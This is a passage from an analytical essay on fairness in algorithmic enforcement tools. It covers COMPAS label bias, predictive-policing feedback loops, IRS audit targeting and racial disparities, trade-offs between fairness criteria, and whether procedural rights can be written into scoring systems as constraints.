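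Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many unrecorded offences it would take to change these findings. They assumed that some white defendants reoffend without being caught and that the record for Black defendants is complete. The second assumption is a simplification, so their measure represents the extra hidden offending among white defendants compared with Black defendants. They calculated the most extreme results that any distribution of the hidden reoffenders across the scores could produce, so they did not have to guess which scores those defendants had received.

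If 4 in every 100 white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration. At about 7 in 100, it would fail however they were distributed. In a second test, only 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if all had a score of 8 out of 10, and 30 were enough when the researchers limited how concentrated they could be in one score.

Different rates of offending may not be the only cause of the gaps in error rates. If 12 in every 100 white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, white defendants would reoffend at the rate recorded for Black defendants. Under most distributions of these hidden reoffenders, the gaps would be wider than those in ProPublica's data. Hidden reoffending also makes the tool's general accuracy uncertain. COMPAS ranks a white defendant who was rearrested above one who was not about 69 per cent of the time. If it were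 tested against true offending instead of rearrest, with the same number of hidden reoffenders, that figure could be between 51 per cent, close to chance, and 84 per cent.

Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. That apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, which would be 6.9 per cent of all white reoffenders, arrested or not.

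These figures are bounds rather than estimates. Twenty hidden reoffenders with the same score is a worst case, and the ranges are wide because the researchers made few assumptions. They also cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime, while the evidence that it affects arrests is strongest in drug cases. This supports the case for correcting the target, because a developer could train a score on violent arrests alone. The score would have less data to learn from, since most arrests are for less serious offences.

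### When the forecast produces its own records

In predictive policing, forecasts affect the data used for later forecasts. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they used to patrol the first more often. Software now sends every patrol to the district with more records. Officers record only what they see, so the next 100 recorded offences all come from the first district. It then has 160 of the 200 records, or 80 per cent, and after another 100 it has 87 per cent. The software's forecasts look more and more accurate because officers find crime wherever it sends them.

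Splitting the patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but preserves the original imbalance. The first district gets 60 per cent of the patrols and supplies, on average, 60 of the next 100 records, so its share stays at 60 per cent however much data is added.

Lum and Isaac tested this with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a company selling crime forecasts, to drug offences that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. For comparison, they used a national survey and a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers simulated extra detections in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted that crime was even more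 concentrated there.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, explains the mathematics with an urn of balls, using a different colour for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls eventually approaches 100 per cent. With crime rates in the ratio 1.1 to 1, a fair share would be 52 per cent.

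Their repair changes the data but not the software. The agency keeps records of only some of the crimes that patrols discover, and keeps a smaller share from places where the software was more likely to send patrols. In the example with proportional patrols, it would keep 40 per cent of the records from the first district and 60 per cent from the second, leaving 24 from each, which matches the equal crime rates. Without such a correction, reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it.

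Both studies are simulations, so neither observed a police force acting on the software's advice. The repair also assumes that officers are equally likely to record a crime in either district once they are there. If they stop people more readily in one district, adjusting for the number of patrols leaves that bias in place.

### Tax audits: whether tax is missing, or how much

Tax audits are the best test of this view in enforcement, because the IRS's random audits avoid the feedback loop that affects police records. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS's own methods are confidential, so the researchers built their own models. Each model selected 0.644 per cent of taxpayers for audit, the average rate in those years, or about 1.1 million people.

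Some of the models predicted whether a return understated tax by more than $200, and others predicted how much tax was missing. Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of understating tax by $500 and another has a 40 per cent chance of understating it by $20,000. The first kind of model ranks the $500 return higher, while the second kind ranks the $20,000 return higher because its expected understatement is $8,000, compared with $450.

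| Method | What it predicts | Missing tax found | Audits of compliant taxpayers | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, close to the IRS's historical method | Whether | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest, a flexible machine-learning method | Whether | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Perfect knowledge of each return | How much | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

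The random forest was much better than the older method at finding returns with something wrong, but it found half as much money. It concentrated audits on people with lower-middle and middle incomes and selected no one in the top fifth. Mistakes on high-income returns are harder to predict, so those returns seldom reach the top of a list ranked by certainty. When the same method predicted amounts instead, its audit rates generally rose with income, roughly as they would with perfect knowledge, and the tax it found more than tripled. Changing the target also worked better than adding fairness criteria to the old one.

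More honest taxpayers were audited when the random forest predicted how much tax was missing instead of whether any was. At 1.1 million audits a year, the shares of compliant people in the table imply about 262,000 audits of compliant people when the model predicts the amount, compared with about 39,000 when it predicts whether tax is missing. A tax agency might accept that for an extra $7 billion, but the gain came from catching larger sums, and the model was wrong about people far more often.

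### Tax audits: which tax to look for

The 2022 study compared income groups. Researchers could not study race until they had access to tax records. According to Stanford HAI (2023), that access followed from an executive order that President Biden signed on his first day in office, requiring federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with researchers at Stanford.

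In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not collect data on race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the estimates against voter records from North Carolina. With this method, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

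Most of the racial gap in audit rates arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. Even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. A computer program that does not use race as an input chooses about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. It does so without human review, which makes it a useful comparison with advisory systems.

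The racial gap in audit selection was explained by the kind of missing tax being targeted, rather than by whether the target was the existence of missing tax or its amount. The IRS has said that its main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for credits that people should not have claimed. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, targeting those credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while targeting all missing tax, from any source, selected them less often.

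Claimants who hide business income owe the most unpaid tax, and they are disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owe counts as an overclaimed credit, so a model that predicts only overclaimed credits ranks them too low. Black claimants' returns appear more likely to break the rules on who may claim a child, an error that such a model detects. The target does not explain the whole gap, which is larger than differences in overclaiming would produce. The researchers suspect that some of the data, such as proxies for child custody, predict less well for some groups than for others.

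Elzayn and colleagues call the narrower target a policy decision, and the IRS has reasons for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that improper payments rose from 24 per cent of EITC spending in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2022, though many come from honest confusion about the rules. Someone who thinks the main duty is to protect a benefit programme will see nothing to correct. Research into the effects of each target cannot settle which purpose should come first.

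### The price of an audit

The weight an agency puts on its own costs can cancel the benefit of a better target. Most EITC audits are done by mail, and an average one takes five hours to close, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Audits in the highest income group can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest. When Black and colleagues gave their models a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits, and ranked returns by the money found per dollar spent, every model selected low-income taxpayers almost exclusively, including the one that predicted amounts. This ranking did raise a lot of money, about $21 billion in the simulation.

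Changing the weights could help here. In an invented example, a postal audit costs the agency $100 and finds $600, while a visit costs $4,000 and finds $16,000. The postal audit ranks first because it finds $6 per dollar spent, against $4 for the visit. If the agency also counts the taxpayer's costs, say $200 in lost time and a delayed refund for the postal audit and $1,000 for the visit, the postal audit finds $2 per dollar and the visit $3.20, so the visit ranks first. Black and colleagues could not do this calculation with real figures because their data covered only the IRS's costs. An agency would have to measure taxpayers' costs and decide how much weight to give them.

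In response to the findings on race, Democratic lawmakers, academics and others urged the IRS to spend some of its new funds on the problem, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Study on Racial Disparities in Audits Fuels Push for IRS Fix*. In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and some other credits. This exposes fewer people to these audits but, unlike a new target, does not by itself change how the IRS ranks the people it might still audit. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has changed the target too.

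### A better target still contains no hearing

Critics of this approach point out that even a perfect forecast of missing tax does not measure whether the taxpayer gets notice or a hearing. About two-thirds of EITC audits begin before the IRS pays the refund, and the IRS holds the money until the audit ends. If the taxpayer does not reply in time, the IRS generally rejects the claim. Claimants receive the same letter and deadline whichever target the system used to select them. The objection is stronger for systems that rank actions, because they can still rank an unlawful shortcut first.

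Supporters reply that fewer wrongful flags mean fewer people exposed to a breach. Suppose a benefits agency flags and suspends 1,000 claimants a year, 600 of them wrongly, and fails to give notice in one case in ten. That makes 100 breaches, 60 of them against people who owe nothing. If a better target reduces the flags to 700, with 300 of them wrong, breaches fall to 70, and only 30 affect people who owe nothing. The agency may be able to correct the target long before it reforms its procedures.

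But this works only if the agency flags fewer people. Agencies often have a fixed number of staff, who work down the list until their time runs out. If this agency still suspends 1,000 claimants, it still commits 100 breaches, though fewer of them affect people who owe nothing. In the tax simulations with a fixed audit rate, every model selected 1.1 million people, and the model that predicted amounts selected a larger number of compliant taxpayers than the one it replaced. The supporters' best result on revenue and income therefore counts against their reply. The model did shift audits towards higher-income taxpayers, whom the IRS more often audits in person, which gives them a better chance to explain themselves. The reply also leaves out people who do owe money, who have the same right to notice.

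Poor procedure can also distort the target. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal EITC audits in which up to 75 per cent of the taxpayers were counted as non-compliant because they did not reply, replied inadequately or never received the letter. A model trained on those results would learn partly to find people who have moved house or cannot understand the form. The two tax studies avoided this in their simulations by using random audits that check returns almost line by line. Without such audits, an agency's records can show who owed money only if its notices reach people and give them time to answer.

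## The case for writing fairness and rights in as constraints

Even with a better target, software can still recommend whatever scores highest. Yeung and Harkens would restrict its recommendations with legal conditions that no gain in accuracy or savings can override, and many computer scientists have worked on similar constraints for fairness. Fairness criteria compare groups, but other conditions, such as a ban on suspending benefits without notice, protect each person individually.

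The best argument for writing procedural rights in as constraints is that an agency can know what its own staff have done. It seldom finds out who committed a crime or hid income, so its targets stay imperfect however carefully it chooses them. But its files can show when it sent a letter, how long it waited and whether an official opened the reply. A constraint on its own conduct therefore avoids most of the label bias that affects predictions. An auditor can also check such a constraint one case at a time, but cannot tell from a single case whether a forecast of 30 per cent was right.

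Testing a constraint on error rates requires a record of who reoffended or owed money, but an agency that adopts one has to say beforehand how much inequality between groups it will accept.

### Three fairness criteria

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several criteria for scores that predict reoffending. In the table, $S$ is the score, $t$ is the cut-off above which the system flags someone, and $Y$ is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not.

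| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups | Meaning for a bail score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)$, at every score $s$ | A score of 7 implies the same chance of reoffending for everyone |
| Equal false positive rates | $P(S>t \mid Y=0)$ | Defendants who will not reoffend run the same risk of a flag |
| Equal selection rates | $P(S>t)$ | The system flags the same share of each group |

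Equal selection rates can suit hiring or university admissions, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. The dispute over COMPAS concerned the other two criteria. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, gives ProPublica's figures for Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

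Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, correctly replied that the scores were calibrated. Using the same data, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

### How both sides could be right

The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who do reoffend, helps show how the two findings are linked. Equal PPVs are closely related to calibration, though a calibrated score with many levels can still have unequal PPVs at a given cut-off. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs at the cut-offs in dispute.

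Take a group in which a share $p$ reoffends, known as the *base rate*. The system misses some of these people, and the share it misses is the false negative rate (FNR). It therefore flags $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group correctly. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group that does not reoffend, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

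$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.25.

| | Base rate 0.50 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
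| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.13 |

With good enough data, a designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.13 while keeping its false negative rate at 0.4. But the share of flagged defendants who reoffend (the PPV) would then rise to about 82 per cent in that group, compared with 60 per cent in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

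In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. These base rates count rearrests, so including the hidden reoffending that Fogliato and colleagues studied would change them.

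Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result without any cut-off. If a score is a calibrated probability, each group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $a$ be the average score of people who reoffend and $b$ the average score of people who do not. Then $pa + (1-p)b = p$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

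If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the left-hand side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all these fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to judges working without software.

### Training a model under a fairness constraint

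Once an agency has chosen a criterion, a developer can impose it without changing the model, by giving each group its own cut-off. Another method converts each score into a percentile within the person's own group. A single cut-off then selects the same share of every group.

*Constrained training* builds the criterion into the model itself. Suppose the agency allows a gap of at most 0.02 between two groups' false positive rates. The program minimises

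$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,(\text{gap} - 0.02)$$

where $\lambda$, called a *multiplier*, is a weight that the program adjusts as it goes. It raises $\lambda$ while the gap is too wide and lowers it, though never below zero, when there is room to spare. For example, $\lambda$ might start at 0 and change each round by five times the excess gap. If the gap is 0.10 after the first round, $\lambda$ rises to 0.40. If the gap then falls to 0.05, $\lambda$ rises to 0.55, and if the next gap is 0.01, $\lambda$ drops back to 0.50. The agency states the permitted gap, and the program searches for the weight.

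The limit applies to averages over the training data, so the model can exceed it when applied to new people. Training can also swing between a model that exceeds the limit and one that is stricter than necessary. One solution is to choose between the two at random in each case, which can meet the limit on average. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a 2016 method by Hardt and colleagues that also randomises decisions, to equalise error rates. Under either method, two defendants with identical records could receive different recommendations, which would be hard to reconcile with a right to reasons.

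Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which detention rule does the most good while satisfying a given fairness criterion. They measured a rule's value as the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detaining people. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above a single cut-off. They proved that if false positive rates or selection rates must be equal across groups, the best rule uses a separate cut-off for each group.

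When the false positive rate within a group must stay the same, a court prevents the most violent crime by detaining everyone above a single risk cut-off. Suppose it detains ten people who each have a 10 per cent risk of committing a violent crime and releases others in the group who have a 40 per cent risk. On average, nine of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. If the court released them and detained fifteen of the riskier people instead, it would still detain nine people who would not have committed one, but it would prevent six crimes rather than one. The court can keep making swaps like this until everyone above some level of risk is detained and everyone below it is free.

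To measure the drawbacks of fairness constraints, the researchers trained a new model on 3,377 Broward County defendants to predict violent rearrest within two years. With a 30 per cent detention rate and the same risk cut-off for everyone, 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants would be jailed before trial. Among those who would not be rearrested for violence, the figures were 32 and 14 per cent. The constraints removed such gaps but had drawbacks.

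| Constraint | Share of detainees below the single cut-off | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Every low-risk detainee takes the place of a riskier person, because the number of detainees is fixed. The estimates also treat all violent crimes as equally harmful and count them by arrests, so label bias could distort the estimates. Separate cut-offs raise a legal problem in the United States, where courts presume that government decisions based explicitly on race are suspect. An agency that adopted them to make its score fairer might have to defend them in court.

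### Is an error rate the right thing to equalise?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates are a poor measure of fairness and that an authority should hold everyone to the same standard. Suppose a society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so its courts detain anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk. In the Broward data, this single standard produces more false positives among Black defendants because more of them have a high estimated risk. A double standard shows in how courts treat people close to the cut-off, but error rates also depend on people far from it. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

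Equalising false positive rates would require a risk cut-off of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The 2018 paper reverses these figures, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard makes sense only in this order.) A white defendant with a 20 per cent risk would go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be released. Black communities could also be harmed, because violent offenders often know their victims.

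An agency can lower its false positive rate by treating people worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend violently, a rate of 25 per cent. Police then arrest 100 Black residents for minor drug offences. None of them would reoffend violently, and the court releases them all before trial. The rate falls to 20 per cent, although nobody is better off and 100 more people have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel also lowered the rate by discarding information about Black defendants. The two groups' rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

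They do not consider calibration sufficient either. A bank's scores could be calibrated even if it rated applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignored their incomes and refused nearly all Black applicants. In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that the leading fairness definitions typically produce policies that are worse than some available alternative on every aim the decision-maker cares about.

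One reply is that a single standard is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. If biased arrest records inflate one group's scores, a cut-off of 25 per cent on paper might really be 20 per cent for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and see no easy solution, though they suggest violent arrests as a better target. They also accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different cut-offs. Huq goes further and would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term net burden on a racial minority. But he too rejects false positive rates as the measure, so his reply supports a different constraint.

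Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, answers people who think fairness is only a matter of calibration. He observes that we do not normally call a hiring process biased just because it lacks calibration. This observation allows for other criteria of fairness, but it does not show that false positive rates should be equal.

Chouldechova gives a more practical reason to care about these rates. Suppose a court jails flagged defendants for 60 days and releases everyone else. At the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 27 days in jail, compared with about 14 for white defendants who would not reoffend. This difference arises even if the score is equally accurate for both groups. A court could reduce it by shortening the detention, without changing the score.

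The objection holds against making equal error rates a hard constraint, because an agency can meet that constraint by making worse decisions, but it is much weaker against measuring error rates and investigating large gaps. A measured gap may still be due to chance. If an audit covers 200 harmless people in each of two groups, and the underlying false positive rate is 20 per cent in both, it will find a gap of 4 percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 20,000 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

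Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a method that takes this uncertainty into account. It considers the size of the gap, how precisely the audit measured it, how many people are in the smaller group and how serious a mistake would be, then recommends correcting the system, monitoring it, collecting more data or doing nothing. In simulations, the method reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2 per cent compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. This shows that it handles statistical noise better, but Fan and Wang do not claim that a statistically stable recommendation is legally or morally correct.

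### Why equal error rates do not secure a hearing

All three criteria in the first table depend only on a person's group, score and later outcome. Suppose two benefits agencies flag the same claimants, and the same claimants turn out to owe money. One agency interviews every flagged claimant before suspending payment, and the other suspends first. The criteria give the same result for both agencies.

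Even with interviews added to the data, an agency could satisfy a requirement of equality by breaching the rights of more people. If it denies a hearing to 10 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, it can make the rates equal by denying a hearing to 10 per cent of both. Comparing groups is still a useful check on procedure, since it might show that letters written only in English rarely get a reply from one community. But the agency owes each claimant a hearing, so the hearing has to be a separate condition in each case.

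### Filters, priorities and breach limits

A filter applies hard constraints before the software ranks the options, and it can handle procedures that take time. When a doubtful claim arrives, the menu might contain only "send a notice" and "close the file". The option to suspend appears only after 14 days have passed since the claimant received the notice and an official has read any reply. Until then, the screen can show the official which condition has not been met.

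The designer also has to decide how the software handles a blank record. If it treats a missing delivery date as proof of delivery, it will offer suspension in the cases where the agency knows least. Treating a blank as "not delivered" protects the claimant and gives staff a reason to keep proper records.

Filters of this kind are not technically difficult, and some enforcement systems already use hard rules, though not necessarily to protect the person concerned. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in Dane County, Wisconsin, that used a pretrial score called the Public Safety Assessment. The system recommended cash bail, regardless of any other factor, if the charge was one of several serious violent offences, if another jurisdiction had extradited the defendant, or if the score included a flag for violence. A hard rule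 could as easily prevent the system from recommending cash bail until a defendant had seen a lawyer.

Software can also rank options by the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties, instead of removing options. In the invented agency from earlier, sending notice and closing the file were both rated 1 for procedure, while immediate suspension was rated 0. Ranking by procedure first and money second puts notice on top, because it recovers more than closing the file. Nobody has to choose a weight for either criterion. But this method still returns an option when all of them are unlawful, so the screen should warn the official when that happens.

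If procedure is rated on a graded scale, trivial differences in the rating can decide the ranking, as they can under a very large weight. Ignoring small differences to avoid this can make the ranking circular. Suppose the software ignores procedural differences of up to 0.1 and compares these options in pairs.

| Option | Procedure | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.5 |
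| C | 0.84 | 0.7 |

B beats A and C beats B, because each recovers more money and the difference in procedure is too small to count. But A beats C, because its procedure rating is 0.16 higher, which is enough to count, so no option comes first. The agency can avoid this cycle by giving the same procedure rating to every option that meets the legal minimum.

When a breach can result from events outside the agency's control, such as a letter going astray, a designer can limit its probability instead of forbidding it outright. But an overall limit can hide who bears the risk. Suppose an agency writes to 10,000 claimants, 500 of whom are homeless, and allows 2 per cent of the letters to go missing. If 200 homeless claimants never receive their letters and everyone else does, the agency meets its limit, yet 40 per cent of its homeless claimants have had no notice.

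A limit on each claimant's own probability of missing a notice would rule out posting notices to homeless people, so staff would have to reach them another way, perhaps through a shelter. The limit should only guide the choice of method in advance. A claimant whose letter never came would still have a right to notice, however likely delivery had been.

### Legal rules written as code

To build a filter, someone has to translate the law into conditions that a computer can check, an approach often called *rules as code*. The invented agency's rule might be:

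```
suspension_available =
    notice_delivered
    AND days_since_delivery >= 14
    AND (reply_read OR no_reply_received)
```

The agency can run this rule on old cases before using it on new ones. Software can also search a large set of rules for contradictions. If one rule forbids suspension during an appeal and another requires it when a claimant moves abroad, a program can find the conflict before a case arises in which both apply. The agency can also date each version of a rule, so that a court can see which version applied when the agency made its decision.

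A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days that an American taxpayer has to petition the Tax Court, is easy to write as a constraint because it needs little interpretation. A right to a *reasonable* opportunity to reply is much harder. A programmer might choose 14 days, which is enough for most claimants but not for one in intensive care.

A coded test is therefore itself a proxy for the legal requirement, and it can fail in the same way as a proxy objective. In the example, `notice_delivered` might mean that a postal worker scanned an envelope at the right building, and `reply_read` might mean that an official clicked on a file. If managers reward staff for clearing cases quickly, staff have an incentive to click without reading. The test would then show full compliance even though claimants received no real hearing.

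American employment law shows how much a coded test can leave out of a legal rule. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a four-fifths rule for comparing the rates at which employers select people from different groups. Computer scientists turned it into a formula that classes a ratio of 0.8 or less between two selection rates as disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on one group. An employer who hires 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the test.

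The law, however, prohibits only unjustified disparities, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful. The formula does not include job performance, so it gives the same answer in both situations.

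An agency can reduce the harm from such gaps by using coded tests only to block actions. If the file contains no record of notice, the software removes the option to suspend. If there is a record, an official must still decide whether the claimant had a fair chance to reply. Mistakes in the code would then cause unnecessary delays more often than unlawful suspensions. But this depends on the official taking that decision seriously, and a green tick on the screen could discourage that.

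### Changing a rule only when the worst case is acceptable

An agency that wants to improve a transparent rule can use *safe policy learning*, which changes the rule only where past data favour the change even on a pessimistic reading. Otherwise, the existing rule stays in place.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the violence flag in Dane County. The Public Safety Assessment gives a defendant points for factors such as a current violent charge, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and it raises the flag at 4 points or more. They used a trial with 1,891 first-arrest cases, in which the judge saw the assessment in 948 cases chosen at random. The trial could not show directly what would happen if the judge saw an assessment without a flag for someone with 5 points, because the system never produced one.

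To fill this gap, the researchers assumed that the effect of the assessment changes between neighbouring points totals by at most three times the largest jump in the trial data. This gave a range of possible effects for each combination the trial had not tested. They chose the cut-off with the best result under the least favourable effects in those ranges.

In a simplified example, suppose a higher cut-off would spare 100 people a flag but could, at worst, lead to 8 more violent offences. If the county considers a violent offence as bad as 10 unnecessary flags, the worst-case harm equals 80 flags, which is less than the 100 spared, so the county raises the cut-off. If it considers an offence as bad as 13 flags, the worst-case harm equals 104 flags, so it keeps the old cut-off.

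With the real data, if a violent offence is given more than 1 but less than 11 times the weight of a flag, the method raises the cut-off from 4 points to 6, which removes 95 per cent of the flags. If the weight is 11 times or more, the method keeps the existing cut-off. The researchers used a confidence level of 80 per cent, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance that the new rule is worse than the old one.

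The county could therefore flag far fewer people, but only if it accepted that weight for a violent offence. When the researchers counted the harm of cash bail instead of the harm of a flag, they found no change they could call safe, because the assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions.

"Safe" here refers to a total in which fewer flags can offset more violence, so this is still compensatory scoring, with protection against uncertainty. The method would protect a procedural right only if the designer also restricted the search to rules that respect it. Such restrictions are possible. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers considered only rules under which a higher risk score could never lead to a more lenient recommendation.

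The guarantee also covers only the average result, so a new rule could be safe overall and still harm a particular group. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest requiring safety for each subgroup separately, but warn that this may leave less room for overall improvement.

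## The case against scoring people for enforcement

Correcting the target and adding hard constraints both leave the scoring in place. The official still receives a number based on how often other people with similar records were arrested or owed money. Some critics think officials should not act on such a number for certain decisions, however well the system is designed. A few argue that the systems do not work as well as their makers promise, a problem that better technology might fix. Others argue that acting on the number would be wrong even if it were accurate.

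### What Wang and colleagues object to

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems in which machine learning produces a rule, the rule predicts a future outcome, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about an individual. COMPAS fits this definition. Software that forecasts crime by district does not, because police use it to decide where to patrol rather than how to treat an individual. The definition can include a score that an official treats as one factor among several, but the objections apply more strongly the closer the score comes to being the only factor.

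Audit and fraud scores fit the definition less well because they concern past conduct that an auditor can check, such as whether a taxpayer understated last year's income. A prediction that a defendant will offend next month can't be checked when it is made, and if a court detains him, nobody will ever find out whether it was right.

To find examples, Wang and colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a machine-learning conference and descriptions of data science competitions. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation. Only two involve enforcement: COMPAS and the child-protection score in Allegheny County. The rest concern hiring, student dropout, credit, suicide, medical care and life insurance.

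A search like this finds prominent and disputed systems, so it cannot show how common a fault is among all systems. Wang and colleagues tested the eight cases against seven objections. They had concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. They attribute the weaker evidence to secretive developers and a shortage of published research. For the two enforcement systems, they had concrete evidence for 12 of the 14 combinations.

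### Seven objections, and what engineers can do about them

A court that knows a defendant is likely to miss his hearing still has to decide what to do. It could detain him, but *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, cites a study in which simple reminders reduced missed appearances. The response can also change the outcome, since a higher bail amount can make reoffending more likely. In Allegheny County, a family might have a high score because it is poor or because a parent is violent, and the score does not show which. Engineers can try to estimate the effect of each possible action instead of the risk alone. Wang and colleagues have since joined a larger group in writing about how to move from prediction to intervention (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). But an agency may have to run experiments and wait years for the results, so it could not buy such a system ready-made.

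A score can also fail because it was trained on data about people unlike those it is used to assess. The Public Safety Assessment was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, yet in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. If every defendant's risk is lower in the same proportion, a court there that detains people with an estimated risk of 20 per cent is detaining people whose actual risk is below 2 per cent. Local data would largely fix this problem, though not a gap in the Allegheny records, which cover families who use public services but omit those who pay for therapy privately.

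People also adapt to being scored. COMPAS's questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess the safer answer. A developer could drop such questions and rely on convictions, which a defendant cannot change. With child-protection scores, parents who feel watched may avoid services that would help them, and that reaction is harder to prevent.

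Someone who wants to contest a score needs an explanation, access to her data, details of the model and an official who can correct mistakes. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some Allegheny families, who had no way of discovering it. Simpler models are easier to explain, but explanations and appeals take staff time and so reduce the savings that made the system attractive. A contestable system would therefore cost more, but an authority willing to pay for it can meet this objection.

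Engineers can do least about the limits of prediction. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A model with two inputs was also nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Newer models might extract more from the same records, but there may be nothing to record before an impulsive crime.

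The other two objections are that recorded outcomes differ from the legal ones and that errors affect some groups more than others. Both are familiar from the disputes over targets and fairness criteria.

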